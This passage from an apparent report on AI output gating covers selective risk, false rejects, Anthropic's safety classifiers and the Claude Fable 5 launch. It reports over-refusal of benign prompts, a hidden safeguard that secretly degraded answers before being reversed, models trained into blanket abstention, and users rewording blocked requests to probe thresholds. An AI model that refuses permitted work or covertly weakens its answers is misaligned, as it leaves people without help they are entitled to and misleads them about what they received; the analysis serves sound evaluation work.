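The table uses the earlier gate that passes 90% of good drafts and 20% of bad ones. It assumes that good and bad drafts have normally distributed scores with equal spreads, and that these distributions don't change when the generator does. Half of the old generator's drafts are good, so the gate accepts 55% of all its drafts. "Matched" means the team has moved the threshold so that the gate accepts 55% again.

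| Out of 1,000 drafts | Good drafts accepted | Bad drafts accepted | Good drafts rejected | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old generator, 50% good | 450 | 100 | 50 | 18% |
| Better generator, 80% good, old threshold | 720 | 40 | 80 | 5% |
| Better generator, matched | 540 | 10 | 260 | 2% |
| Worse generator, 30% good, old threshold | 270 | 140 | 30 | 34% |
| Worse generator, matched | 289 | 261 | 11 | 47% |

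With the better generator, matching the old accept rate means rejecting 180 more good drafts to stop 30 more bad ones, and users would get no more answers than before the upgrade. With the worse generator, matching the old rate hides the decline by letting through 121 more bad drafts.

Keeping the old threshold isn't always right either, because a higher accept rate can mean that the drafts are better or only that they score higher. With the better generator in the table, the gate accepts 76% of drafts at the old threshold, and 5% of those are bad. If instead a generator still got only half its drafts right but they all scored higher, the gate could also accept 76%, and about 35% of those would be bad. Labeling a few dozen accepted drafts would usually be enough to distinguish the two cases.

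Shire and Kim studied a related problem with probes that detect harmful prompts. After an update, they reset the thresholds on unlabelled traffic so that the probes flagged the same share of all prompts as before. This worked well when 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update. When the harmful share rose from 1% to 5%, the method set the threshold too high, and on one of their two datasets the probes caught only 21 to 23% of harmful prompts.

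Iyengar's approach avoids this by matching the accept rate for good outputs only. In effect, it sets a threshold that rejects at most 10% of the new generator's good outputs. With 200 good outputs, the sampling error in that rate is about two percentage points.

Labels from older generators are a poor substitute for labels from the updated model. In a separate test, Iyengar used results from the oldest of 175 coding systems to predict how many problems later systems would solve. With small samples, every prediction method gave estimates far too low because the later systems were much stronger.

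A statistical certificate for the old threshold doesn't cover a new model. If the team certifies a new threshold at 95% confidence after every update, each certificate has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. Weekly updates could then produce two or three unsafe thresholds a year. The team should therefore keep labelling some outputs after launch and be ready to restore the previous version.

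## What a wrong threshold costs in deployed systems

A gate's false accepts and false rejects usually harm different people, and seldom the people who set the threshold. When a quality gate accepts a wrong answer, the user who relies on it is harmed, whereas harmful output that gets through a safety gate often gives the user what they asked for and harms someone else. A false reject leaves the user with no answer, a delayed one or a worse one.

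| | User | Third parties | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| False accept at a quality gate | Relies on a bad answer | Suffer if the user acts on it | Loses the user's trust |
| False accept at a safety gate | May get what they wanted | Bear most of the harm | Faces blame and legal risk |
| False reject | Gets nothing, a weaker answer or a delay | Lose what the user would have done with the answer | Pays for retries, a fallback or review |

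Every rejection, right or wrong, creates more work for the operator. In the earlier example where 10% of drafts are bad, reviewing the 170 rejected drafts at three minutes each would take 8.5 hours, more than half of it spent on good drafts. Regenerating drafts usually takes less work than reviewing them, but each retry is another chance to accept a bad draft.

### Retinal screening in Thailand

In 2018 and 2019, clinics in Thailand tested a Google system that screens photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The system first checked the quality of each photograph and rejected those below its standard without grading them. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) covers 11 of the clinics. In the first six months, the system rejected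 21% of 1,838 photographs.

The strict standard was meant to prevent wrong diagnoses. But most of the clinics had no room they could darken properly, which made good photographs hard to take. Nurses also thought some of the rejected photographs were clear enough to read. Under the study's rules, a patient whose photograph failed had to see a specialist, which could mean a day off work and a trip to a hospital for someone with healthy eyes.

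The 21% includes photographs that really were unreadable, so it is not a false-reject rate. Google later changed what happened after a rejection instead of changing the threshold. Eye specialists reviewed the rejected photographs and the patients' records before anyone had to travel, which made each rejection less of a burden on the patient.

### Code suggestions

A programmer can dismiss a bad code suggestion in seconds, so code suggestion tools can use much more lenient thresholds. *Resolving Code Review Comments with ML* (Frömmgen and Kharatyan, 2023) describes a Google tool that proposes edits to resolve human reviewers' comments. The tool shows an edit only if the model's confidence passes a threshold, which the team set so that half of the edits shown would be correct on test data. A higher target would have meant fewer suggestions, and a lower one would have meant more wrong edits,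 which waste programmers' time and make them trust the tool less.

A selective risk of 50% would be unacceptable in eye screening, but it is more tolerable here because the programmer already knows what the reviewer asked for and can see whether the edit does it. The 50% is an average over all the edits shown, so if the model's confidence ranks edits reasonably well, those that only just pass are correct less than half the time.

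Uber sets a higher target for its review tool, uReview, because engineers don't ask for its comments. Roy Choudhary and colleagues report that engineers rate more than 75% of the comments useful and act on more than 65%. Engineers see only the comments that pass the gate, so neither figure measures how many useful comments it rejects.

### The selective labels problem

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as their main example. A court finds out whether a defendant will turn up for trial only if the judge releases them, so the records contain no direct evidence of whether jailed defendants would have turned up. A gate creates the same gap, because only accepted outputs get ratings, edits or complaints.

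A team that watches only the accepted outputs can easily make its gate too strict. For example, a team might start with the gate that passes 90% of good drafts and 20% of bad ones. If it raises the threshold until half of the good drafts fail, only about 2% of the bad ones still pass, assuming that scores for good and bad drafts are normally distributed with equal spreads. When 10% of all drafts are bad, the share of bad drafts among those that users see falls from 2.4% to 0.4%. Measures based on user feedback improve, but the gate now discards 450 good drafts for every 1,000 drafts it scores.

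The gap can also affect the next scorer. Atlassian's classifier learned from comments that programmers had seen and either acted on or ignored. If a later version learns only from comments that passed the gate, its training data will be missing any kind of comment that the current version wrongly scores low, so retraining won't correct the mistake.

The remedy is to audit a random sample of the rejections. If the team reviews a share q of them and finds G_r good outputs, the gate has rejected about G_r/q good outputs in all. With G_a as the number of good outputs accepted,

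$$\text{false-reject rate}\approx\frac{G_r/q}{G_a+G_r/q}$$

Suppose the gate has accepted 8,100 good drafts and rejected 1,700 drafts. The team reads 100 of the rejections and finds 53 good ones, which implies about 900 false rejects, or 10% of all good drafts. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate is between about 8% and 12%. If the sample is random, 100 reviews are therefore enough to notice a serious problem. Complaints can't replace these reviews because they come from users who noticed a rejection and cared enough to write.

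A team can also run a shadow deployment, scoring outputs for a while without blocking any. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) did something similar with old data in *When to Show a Suggestion?*. They used records of 535 programmers working with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as people type, to test a gate that would hide suggestions the programmer was likely to reject. Copilot had shown all those suggestions, so the researchers knew how programmers had responded to the ones the gate would have hidden. The gate could have hidden a large share of the unwanted suggestions. The researchers also warn that rewarding a system for accepted suggestions can lower the quality of its suggestions, so even complete feedback may measure the wrong thing.

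False accepts by safety gates are also hard to detect, because they are rare and someone who wanted a harmful answer won't report getting one. If one in 100,000 accepted outputs is harmful, a team would have to read about 300,000 random ones for a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful output. Developers therefore measure false accepts mostly on collections of harmful requests, which may differ from what real users send.

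### Refusals under two generations of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published more than most companies about how often its safety gates block real users. Its Constitutional Classifiers learn from examples that a language model generates from a "constitution", a list of rules about allowed and forbidden content. The versions in the two papers below cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

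The first-generation classifiers described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 more refusals, and added 23.7% to computing costs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% for the second generation, measured in a shadow deployment on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls this an 87% drop.

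The two numbers measure slightly different things. The 0.38% is counted in conversations and is an increase over a model with no classifiers, while the 0.05% is the share of all queries flagged, including any harmful ones. Cunningham and colleagues also built their own version of the first-generation design and compared it with three newer systems.

| System | Production queries refused | Computing cost of the gate |
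|---|---|---|
| First-generation design, separate classifiers for request and answer | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, small classifier then larger one | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages, probe then classifier | 0.050% | 3.5 |

In this comparison, refusals fell by about a third between the first-generation design and the final system. Adding a second stage barely changed the refusal rate but cut the cost by a factor of more than five, which was the cascade's main contribution.

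In the final system, a probe reads the generator's activations on all traffic, which adds almost no computation because the generator has already produced them. When the probe's score passes a lenient threshold, the system calls a larger classifier and decides using a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99% of the escalated traffic. If the system had refused everything the probe escalated, users would have seen about 110 times as many refusals.

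In the earlier two-stage version, the first classifier was a third the size of the second and read all traffic, while the second read about 10% of it. Together they used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything. With a probe that uses almost no compute and 5.5% escalation, that figure falls to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the two-stage version's, which matches the reported saving.

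The later stages of a cascade can't catch a harmful exchange that the first stage misses. If the first stage escalates 99% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those, the system catches 94%. The first threshold therefore has to be lenient enough to escalate almost everything harmful. Paid testers who tried to get harmful answers found about 0.005 serious failures per thousand attempts with the final system, versus 0.019 with the first-generation design. So the lower refusal rate doesn't seem to have come from letting more harmful answers through.

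The gate that Cunningham and colleagues built checks an answer while the generator is still writing it. Its probe scores every token, so a single high score could cut off a harmless answer. To reduce such false rejects, they trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens and use a running average in deployment, so that only sustained high scores trigger the gate. In training, they also penalised confident alarms on harmless text especially heavily.

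When the probe and the external classifiers were set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the classifiers did. A scientist could therefore have benign requests refused much more often by one gate than by another with the same overall refusal rate.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic put this kind of gate on a much broader range of requests when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. The model's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy its abilities by training on its answers. When a classifier detected such a request, Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answered instead, and the user saw a notice. A few selected organizations got the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5.

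Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons. In the launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that it was no longer certain this was enough, because the new model could do more real scientific work and well-resourced groups might use it for dangerous research. So at first, Anthropic sent almost all biology questions to the weaker model.

In August, Anthropic explained that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and that holding Fable 5 back until the classifiers were more precise would have delayed it by weeks or months. In the terms of Chow's rule, the harm from a false accept was enormous, while a competent fallback model kept the harm from a rejection fairly low. Programmers and writers benefited from the early release, but biologists got little from the new model.

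The scorer also had a hard task, because harmful and useful biology can look alike. Making a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen it protects against. Scientists isolated toxic parts of snake venom to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. If a classifier can't distinguish requests for help with such work from dangerous ones, it has to block both. Anthropic calls the harmless requests it blocks for this reason a "safety margin", and made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

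The launch announcement said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct blocks, so it isn't a false-reject rate. It is also a poor guide to the rate for any particular group. If 4% of sessions concerned biology and all of them triggered the safeguards, the average could still be below 5%.

Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the fallback the day after launch, though the model answered it normally a day later. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* reports that a researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling was blocked after typing "Hello". Anthropic's checks may have reacted to something else in that case, since they cover everything the model reads, including stored memory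 and files, according to the company's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*.

Security researchers had similar trouble. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM as saying that Fable 5 refused even to read a blog post, and Matt Suiche as saying that asking for secure code set off the safeguards. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". These reports show that the gate made false rejects, but not how many. The Register asked Anthropic for a figure and got no immediate answer.

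Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 requests and answers for 30 days, partly to find false positives. Because of this policy, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified evaluations. It would have had to leave its private questions on Anthropic's servers.

Not all later changes reduced false rejects. Anthropic temporarily suspended access to Fable 5, then restored it with a new cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic acknowledged that this classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

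### The August retraining

On August 7, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier that had reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Most ordinary questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork would now reach Fable 5, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design would still go to the fallback model, which by then was Opus 5.

A more lenient threshold would also have reduced fallbacks, but only a better scorer can do so without missing more harmful requests. In the invented example below, which assumes normally distributed scores with equal spreads, each change cuts false rejects by 85%.

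| | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 20% | 1% |
| Original classifier, more lenient threshold | 3% | 10% |
| Better classifier | 3% | 1% |

Anthropic tried to improve the scorer. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic says the retrained classifier is better at telling harmless requests from those with both good and bad uses. Rewriting the rules can also reduce fallbacks by changing which requests count as restricted, even if the scorer is no more accurate.

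Only the miss rates before and after would show how much each change contributed, and Anthropic hasn't published them for biology. It says it checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research requests. With the numbers in the table, a classifier that misses 10% of harmful requests would fit that description about as well as one that misses 1%.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, which succeeded Fable 5 in September, reports that the classifiers got the top score on a test of how many harmful cyber requests they flag. They also block much less defensive coding than Fable 5's classifiers did, though more than Opus 5's. For a separate test, Anthropic took traffic flagged by its monitoring probes, sampled requests to find software vulnerabilities, and had a language model grade them. Requests the probes missed couldn't enter that test,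 so the selective labels problem affects the evaluation as well as the gate.

A more capable generator may need a stricter gate, because each miss could do more harm even if the classifier is as accurate as before. For example, Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for cyber requests to Fable 5.1 because the model had become better at cyberattacks.

### The effect on measured ability

A gate can change what a benchmark measures. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the model-testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 once by counting Opus 4.8's answer whenever Fable 5 refused, and once by counting every refusal as a failure.

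| Test | With fallback answers | Refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |

On GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th. The 37.6-point gap consists of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly, so the gate must have blocked at least that share of the test. Because these are exam questions, most of the blocks were presumably false rejects. The overall index hardly moved because it contains few such questions. Most customers could therefore ignore the gate unless, like a science company, they ask many questions of this kind.

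Which of the two scores a customer gets depends on the fallback. Anthropic's own apps switch to another model automatically. Developers who call the model from their own software have to turn the fallback on, and Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warn in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that every request must include the setting. If a retry button or a helper agent sends a request without it, the user gets a refusal.

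The Fable 5.1 system card allows a more direct comparison, because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share the same weights and differ only in safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 difficult engineering and science tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The 5.1-point gap is about twice its standard error, so it's probably real, but its size is uncertain. The tasks include computational biology, which Fable 5.1's classifiers often restrict.

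On Toolathlon, which tests the use of office and business software, the safeguards interrupted 15 of 324 attempts. The fallback model took over in 11 of them, and the other four failed. These failures lowered the score by at most 1.2 points.

Long tasks give a gate many chances to make a false reject. When Anthropic tested teams of Fable 5.1 agents on ProgramBench, in which a model rebuilds a program from its compiled version, the fallback model completed fewer than 1% of the turns. But 72% of the runs contained at least one such turn. If each turn has an independent chance f of being flagged, the chance of at least one flag in n turns is

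$$1-(1-f)^n$$

At a refusal rate of 0.05% per turn, a 100-turn task has a 5% chance of an interruption, and a 1,000-turn task has a 39% chance. A refusal rate that is negligible in a chatbot can be a frequent nuisance for an agent that works all day. Rates per query, per turn and per session also measure different things, which is one reason Fable 5's "less than 5% of sessions" is hard to compare with the earlier classifiers' 0.05% of queries.

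A single false reject can also affect the rest of a conversation. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays with the weaker model after a fallback unless the user switches back. Switching back may trigger the gate again because the flagged text is still in the conversation.

Some users are now also charged for wrongly blocked requests. Bricken and colleagues write that, at launch, Anthropic didn't charge for the input of a request it blocked before the model had written anything. It now charges for such blocks in three categories: biology, copying attempts and the development of advanced AI models. It says this discourages coordinated attempts to get around the safeguards, and it chose those categories because they had the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a wrongly blocked request of 100,000 tokens in one of these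 categories would cost the user $1, plus the price of the fallback answer.

### The hidden safeguard

When one of Fable 5's launch safeguards detected a request about developing advanced AI models, such as building the infrastructure to train them, it deliberately worsened Fable 5's answer without telling the user. Anthropic feared helping other developers build similarly risky systems without comparable safeguards, according to the model's system card, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Anthropic expected the measure to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

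AI researchers objected strongly, and Anthropic reversed the policy the day after launch, so that flagged requests would go openly to Opus 4.8. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, which takes time, while a hidden one "can be targeted more narrowly", with very few false positives. Anthropic apologised for what it called the wrong trade-off, and a spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

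The argument has some merit, because a user who sees every block can reword a request until it passes and so learn where the threshold lies. To keep harmful requests out, the operator then has to make the threshold stricter, which blocks more legitimate users.

But a hidden gate also makes each false reject more harmful. A user who sees a fallback notice can rephrase the question, try another tool or treat the answer with more caution. A user who gets a secretly weakened answer may rely on it, so a hidden false reject does the same damage as a false accept at a quality gate. Hiding the gate also removes the complaints that would reveal its mistakes. The 0.03% estimate covered all affected traffic, and without complaints only an internal audit could have shown how much of that traffic was legitimate work.

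Later experience gives some reason to doubt that a visible gate must be much broader. By September, the safeguard for AI development had been visible for about three months, and Anthropic's help page listed it among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates. However, the page gives no figures and compares the safeguard only with Anthropic's other gates, including a cybersecurity gate that Anthropic describes as intentionally broad.

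## How gating differs from selective prediction and trained abstention

Researchers studied classifiers that can decline to answer long before chatbots had gates. Chow published on the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1957 and 1970, and El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, set out definitions that are still in use. They describe a selective classifier as a pair of functions. The predictor f gives an answer f(x) to an input x, and the selector g determines whether to release it, with g(x) = 1 for accept and 0 for reject. (A value in between means accepting at random with that probability.) Coverage Φ and selective risk R are then

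$$\Phi = E[g(X)], \qquad R=\frac{E[\ell(f(X),Y)\,g(X)]}{\Phi}$$

where ℓ is a loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. In this notation, a gate is a selector that equals 1 whenever the score reaches the threshold.

El-Yaniv and Wiener asked how much coverage is possible with no errors. If one rule in a finite list of candidates is always right, a selector can avoid all errors by rejecting every input on which the rules that fit the training data disagree. The share of inputs it rejects shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. With infinitely many candidates, such as all linear classifiers, an error-free selector may have to reject every input on some distributions. The proofs also assume noise-free labels, which few real tasks have. A team that insists on almost no false accepts may therefore have to give up most of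 its coverage.

### The risk–coverage curve

Lowering a threshold step by step traces a curve of selective risk against coverage. In the invented example below, a scorer has rated ten answers, six of them correct, and the gate accepts them from the highest score down.

| Threshold | Answer added | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | correct | 10% | 0% |
| 0.94 | correct | 20% | 0% |
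| 0.91 | wrong | 30% | 33% |
| 0.86 | correct | 40% | 25% |
| 0.80 | correct | 50% | 20% |
| 0.74 | correct | 60% | 17% |
| 0.65 | wrong | 70% | 29% |
| 0.52 | correct | 80% | 25% |
| 0.40 | wrong | 90% | 33% |
| 0.21 | wrong | 100% | 40% |

The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) is the average of the last column, about 22%. Lower is better. A scorer that put all six correct answers first would get 11%, and random scores would average 40%. The curve isn't monotone, and raising the threshold from 0.74 to 0.91 would double the selective risk.

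Errors with high scores affect the AURC more than the AUROC. If the wrong answer at 0.91 had received the highest score, the AUROC would fall from 0.79 to 0.71, but the AURC would rise from 22% to 37%. The AURC depends on the generator too, since more correct answers lower the whole curve even if the scorer ranks no better. It also averages over coverage levels that a team may never use.

It's often more useful to compare two systems at the same coverage. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. Out of all questions, the first model answers about 5% correctly and 0.05% incorrectly, while the second answers 72% correctly and 8% incorrectly. We can't tell from these figures which model is better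 at picking the questions to answer, because the second might also be 99% accurate on the 5% it is most confident about.

### Is a gate selective prediction under another name?

The definitions fit almost any gate, but the results built on them depend on the assumptions that scores order outputs by quality, each input gets one decision, calibration data resemble live traffic, and, in Chow's version, every rejection carries the same penalty.

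A threshold gives the lowest possible risk at each coverage only if higher-scoring outputs are at least as likely to be good as lower-scoring ones. Classifiers and probes trained on correctness labels come fairly close to meeting this condition. Reward models often don't, because their scores can shift from prompt to prompt. Chow's rule then fails, and a stricter gate may not be safer. Confidence bounds on selective risk still hold, though coverage may be low.

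Another difference is that preference scores estimate what people like, while selective prediction research mostly uses questions with reference answers and counts an output as bad if it's wrong. El-Yaniv and Wiener's loss can measure either, so a team could define a bad output as one that annotators dislike without changing the mathematics. But the resulting certificate would limit only how often the gate accepts disliked outputs, not how often it accepts false ones that annotators like. The labels used to set the threshold matter more here than the labels used to train the scorer. A team can certify a preference-trained score against correctness labels, though it will probably have to reject many correct answers.

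Tools that drop rejected outputs, such as Atlassian's and Uber's comment filters, make one decision per output. So does a gate that sends each rejected request straight to a fallback. A gate that retries no longer fits selective prediction, because it can make several decisions for one request. A team can fix this by treating the whole retry loop as a single predictor that returns either one output or nothing. The definitions and bounds of selective prediction then apply again, provided that the labels come from complete runs with the same limit on attempts. If an agent's gate checks every turn, the whole task should be treated as one prediction.

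El-Yaniv and Wiener assume that all examples are independent draws from one distribution. A gate roughly meets this condition just after its team has calibrated it on a random sample of its own traffic. The condition fails when new kinds of users arrive or a model changes. The gate itself can also cause it to fail, because people reword requests that were blocked. In these cases the ranking may still be good, but the certificate no longer applies.

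A fixed rejection cost is the premise that least suits gates with a fallback model. Suppose the generator has a 60% chance of answering one request correctly and the fallback has a 50% chance. On another request, their chances are 90% and 99%. A gate with a threshold of 0.80 sends the first request to the fallback and keeps the generator's answer to the second, and both choices are wrong. If the two models cost the same to run, the gate should accept whenever the generator is more likely than the fallback to be right, so it needs to estimate each model's chance of being right.

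Limiting selective risk, as the bounded-improvement model in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* does, avoids this difficulty because it doesn't require a penalty for each rejection. But selective risk doesn't include the fallback's mistakes. If a gate accepts 80% of requests at 5% selective risk and the fallback gets 30% of the rest wrong, 10% of all requests get a wrong answer.

The claim therefore holds for a gate that scores one output per request, discards those that fail, and uses a threshold recently fitted to its own traffic. With retry loops or fallback models, the gate becomes part of a larger system, and the team has to measure the errors of that whole system.

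### The generator's own confidence

Most gates use a separate scorer to decide whether to accept or reject an output. A team can instead set a threshold on the generator's own confidence, or train the generator to answer "I don't know".

The probability a generator gives to its own output is the confidence measure that takes the least compute. Another option is self-verification, where the same model is asked whether its answer is correct and the probability of "True" is the score. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) tested five models with up to eight billion parameters on two multiple-choice sets, ARC-Challenge (hard science questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions).

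Phalod compared self-verification with two scores, one based on the average log-probability of each option's tokens and the other on the sum. Neither score requires a second pass through the model. The table gives error rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model that gained most from self-verification.

| Score | ARC-Challenge, 80% coverage | ARC-Challenge, 50% coverage | TruthfulQA, 80% coverage | TruthfulQA, 50% coverage |
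|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 36.9% | 36.2% | 44.4% | 39.2% |
| Self-verification | 27.1% | 12.1% | 39.5% | 35.1% |
| Total log-probability | 23.5% | 14.8% | 37.5% | 25.7% |

On ARC-Challenge, self-verification reduced the error rate at 80% coverage from 36.9% to 27.1%, a large gain over the average-based score. The total-based score reduced it even further, without an extra call to the model. Self-verification did better than the total-based score only at coverage of 50% or less. On TruthfulQA, self-verification brought only a small gain, and the total-based score beat it at both coverage levels.

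This comparison mixes the ability to choose the right option with the ability to tell right choices from wrong ones. The total-based score was used for both, while self-verification was used only to judge options chosen with the average-based score. On ARC-Challenge, self-verification separated right from wrong answers much better, with an AUROC of 0.886 against 0.753. The total-based score's lower error rate at 80% coverage therefore probably came from choosing the right option more often.

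Some models judged their own answers worse than chance. TinyLlama-1.1B's AUROC on TruthfulQA fell from 0.562 with the average-based score to 0.363 with self-verification, so it tended to be more confident in its wrong answers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, a reasoning-trained model, also did worse with self-verification on both sets. Changing the wording of the verification prompt lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.620 to 0.548. One plausible explanation is that models repeat learned misconceptions when asked to check their answers, but Phalod didn't test for that. Larger models may be better at checking themselves, though the DeepSeek result shows that size alone doesn't ensure it.

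### A scoring rule for "I don't know"

Under right-or-wrong grading, "I don't know" scores the same as an error, so a guess can only help. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way, with no credit for abstaining. They propose stating a confidence target t in each question's instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and an error loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer is right with probability p, the expected score for answering is

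$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

Answering has a positive expected score only when p, the probability that the answer is correct, is above the threshold t. The penalty for an error is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. At t = 0 there is no penalty, as in ordinary grading. The rule is equivalent to Chow's, except that the model being graded has to apply the threshold itself.

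A confidence target is stricter than a minimum average accuracy. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 60% chance on the rest. With a confidence target of t = 0.7, it should answer only the first half, and its accuracy will be 90%. A gate that only had to keep average accuracy above 70% could accept every answer, and 75% would be right. The confidence target suits cases where each doubtful answer does harm on its own, while the average is a better fit when a developer has promised an overall error rate.

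Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that a single model can be optimal at every confidence threshold if its instructions state the threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) provides some evidence that models respond to such instructions. In its experiments, Google's open model Gemma 27B abstained more often as the stated threshold rose. With no threshold, it answered unless its confidence was below about 39%.

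### Training a model to follow the threshold

The scoring rule can also be used as a training reward. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a random threshold t in each prompt. The trained model refused about as often whatever the threshold, and it refused too much even at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty.

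They had more success when the model reported its confidence and a separate rule applied the threshold afterwards. If c is the reported confidence and v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward was

$$v-(c-v)^2$$

Wu and colleagues derive this reward by rescaling the threshold rule and averaging it over all values of t. If an answer is right with probability p and the model reports confidence c, the expected reward is 2cp − c². This is highest when c = p, so the model does best by reporting its confidence honestly. On a set of competition problems from 2024, the reported confidence had an AUROC of 0.955, against 0.877 for a model trained only to be correct. The model trained to report its confidence was also more accurate, at 75.5% against 70.5%.

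Wu and colleagues attributed the failure with stated thresholds to the noise of training across so many thresholds. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found a more specific cause in GRPO, the training algorithm. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts their average reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose half the responses to a prompt are wrong and the other half abstain. At t = 0.5 the rewards are −1 and 0, which become −1 and +1. At t = 0.9 the rewards are −9 and 0, but they also become −1 and +1 because the division removes the difference in penalty size. The size of the penalty affects the normalized rewards only when a group contains correct answers, errors and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

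He et al. removed the division. Penalties near t = 1 then became large enough to dominate training, so they multiplied all three rewards by (1 − t)^b and raised b from 0 to 1 during training. This scaling doesn't change when answering is worthwhile, because it multiplies the expected score by a positive number. The resulting model followed its instructions. As the requested accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, a four-billion-parameter version went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to about 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. When they restored the division, the model again behaved almost identically at every threshold.

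A model that responds to an accuracy target doesn't necessarily reach it. At the 90% target, the model trained by He and colleagues averaged about 81% accuracy on the questions it chose to answer. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of obscure factual questions of which the model could answer only about 5%, its accuracy fell short of the target by an average of 38 percentage points. They also trained a 30-billion-parameter version and compared it with a model that reports its confidence. The two had similar error rates at equal coverage. The version with stated targets could reach lower coverage. It also offered finer control, because the other model reported only round values such as 0.8 and 0.9.

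Training can also push a model into abstaining on everything. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026), Che, Yuan and colleagues explain why it may then get stuck. If the model abstains with probability a, the training signal that would change this is proportional to a(1 − a), which approaches zero as a approaches 1. Training usually also pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but that pull shrinks by the same factor. The researchers reproduced the collapse in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on questions it could still solve. Their remedy, which resembles that of Wu and colleagues, is to make the model always answer and report a confidence, and to apply the threshold only at deployment.

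### Trained abstention against thresholded scores

Two papers from October 2026 compare trained abstention with a gate. Zhang and colleagues tested three models with seven or eight billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. They mainly compared the gate with TruthRL, a training method that scores correct answers 1, abstentions 0 and errors −1. For each trained model, they set the gate's threshold so that both answered the same share of questions.

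They then separated the errors that training corrected from those that abstaining avoided. The table applies their percentages for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA to 1,000 questions. The gate's score was semantic entropy, as in Dong and Shinnou's tests.

| Out of 1,000 questions, 727 answered | Original model with gate | TruthRL |
|---|---|---|
| Original model's errors | 398 | 398 |
| Errors corrected by training, net | 0 | 45 |
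| Errors avoided by not answering | 237 | 235 |
| Errors remaining | 161 | 118 |
| Selective risk | 22.1% | 16.2% |

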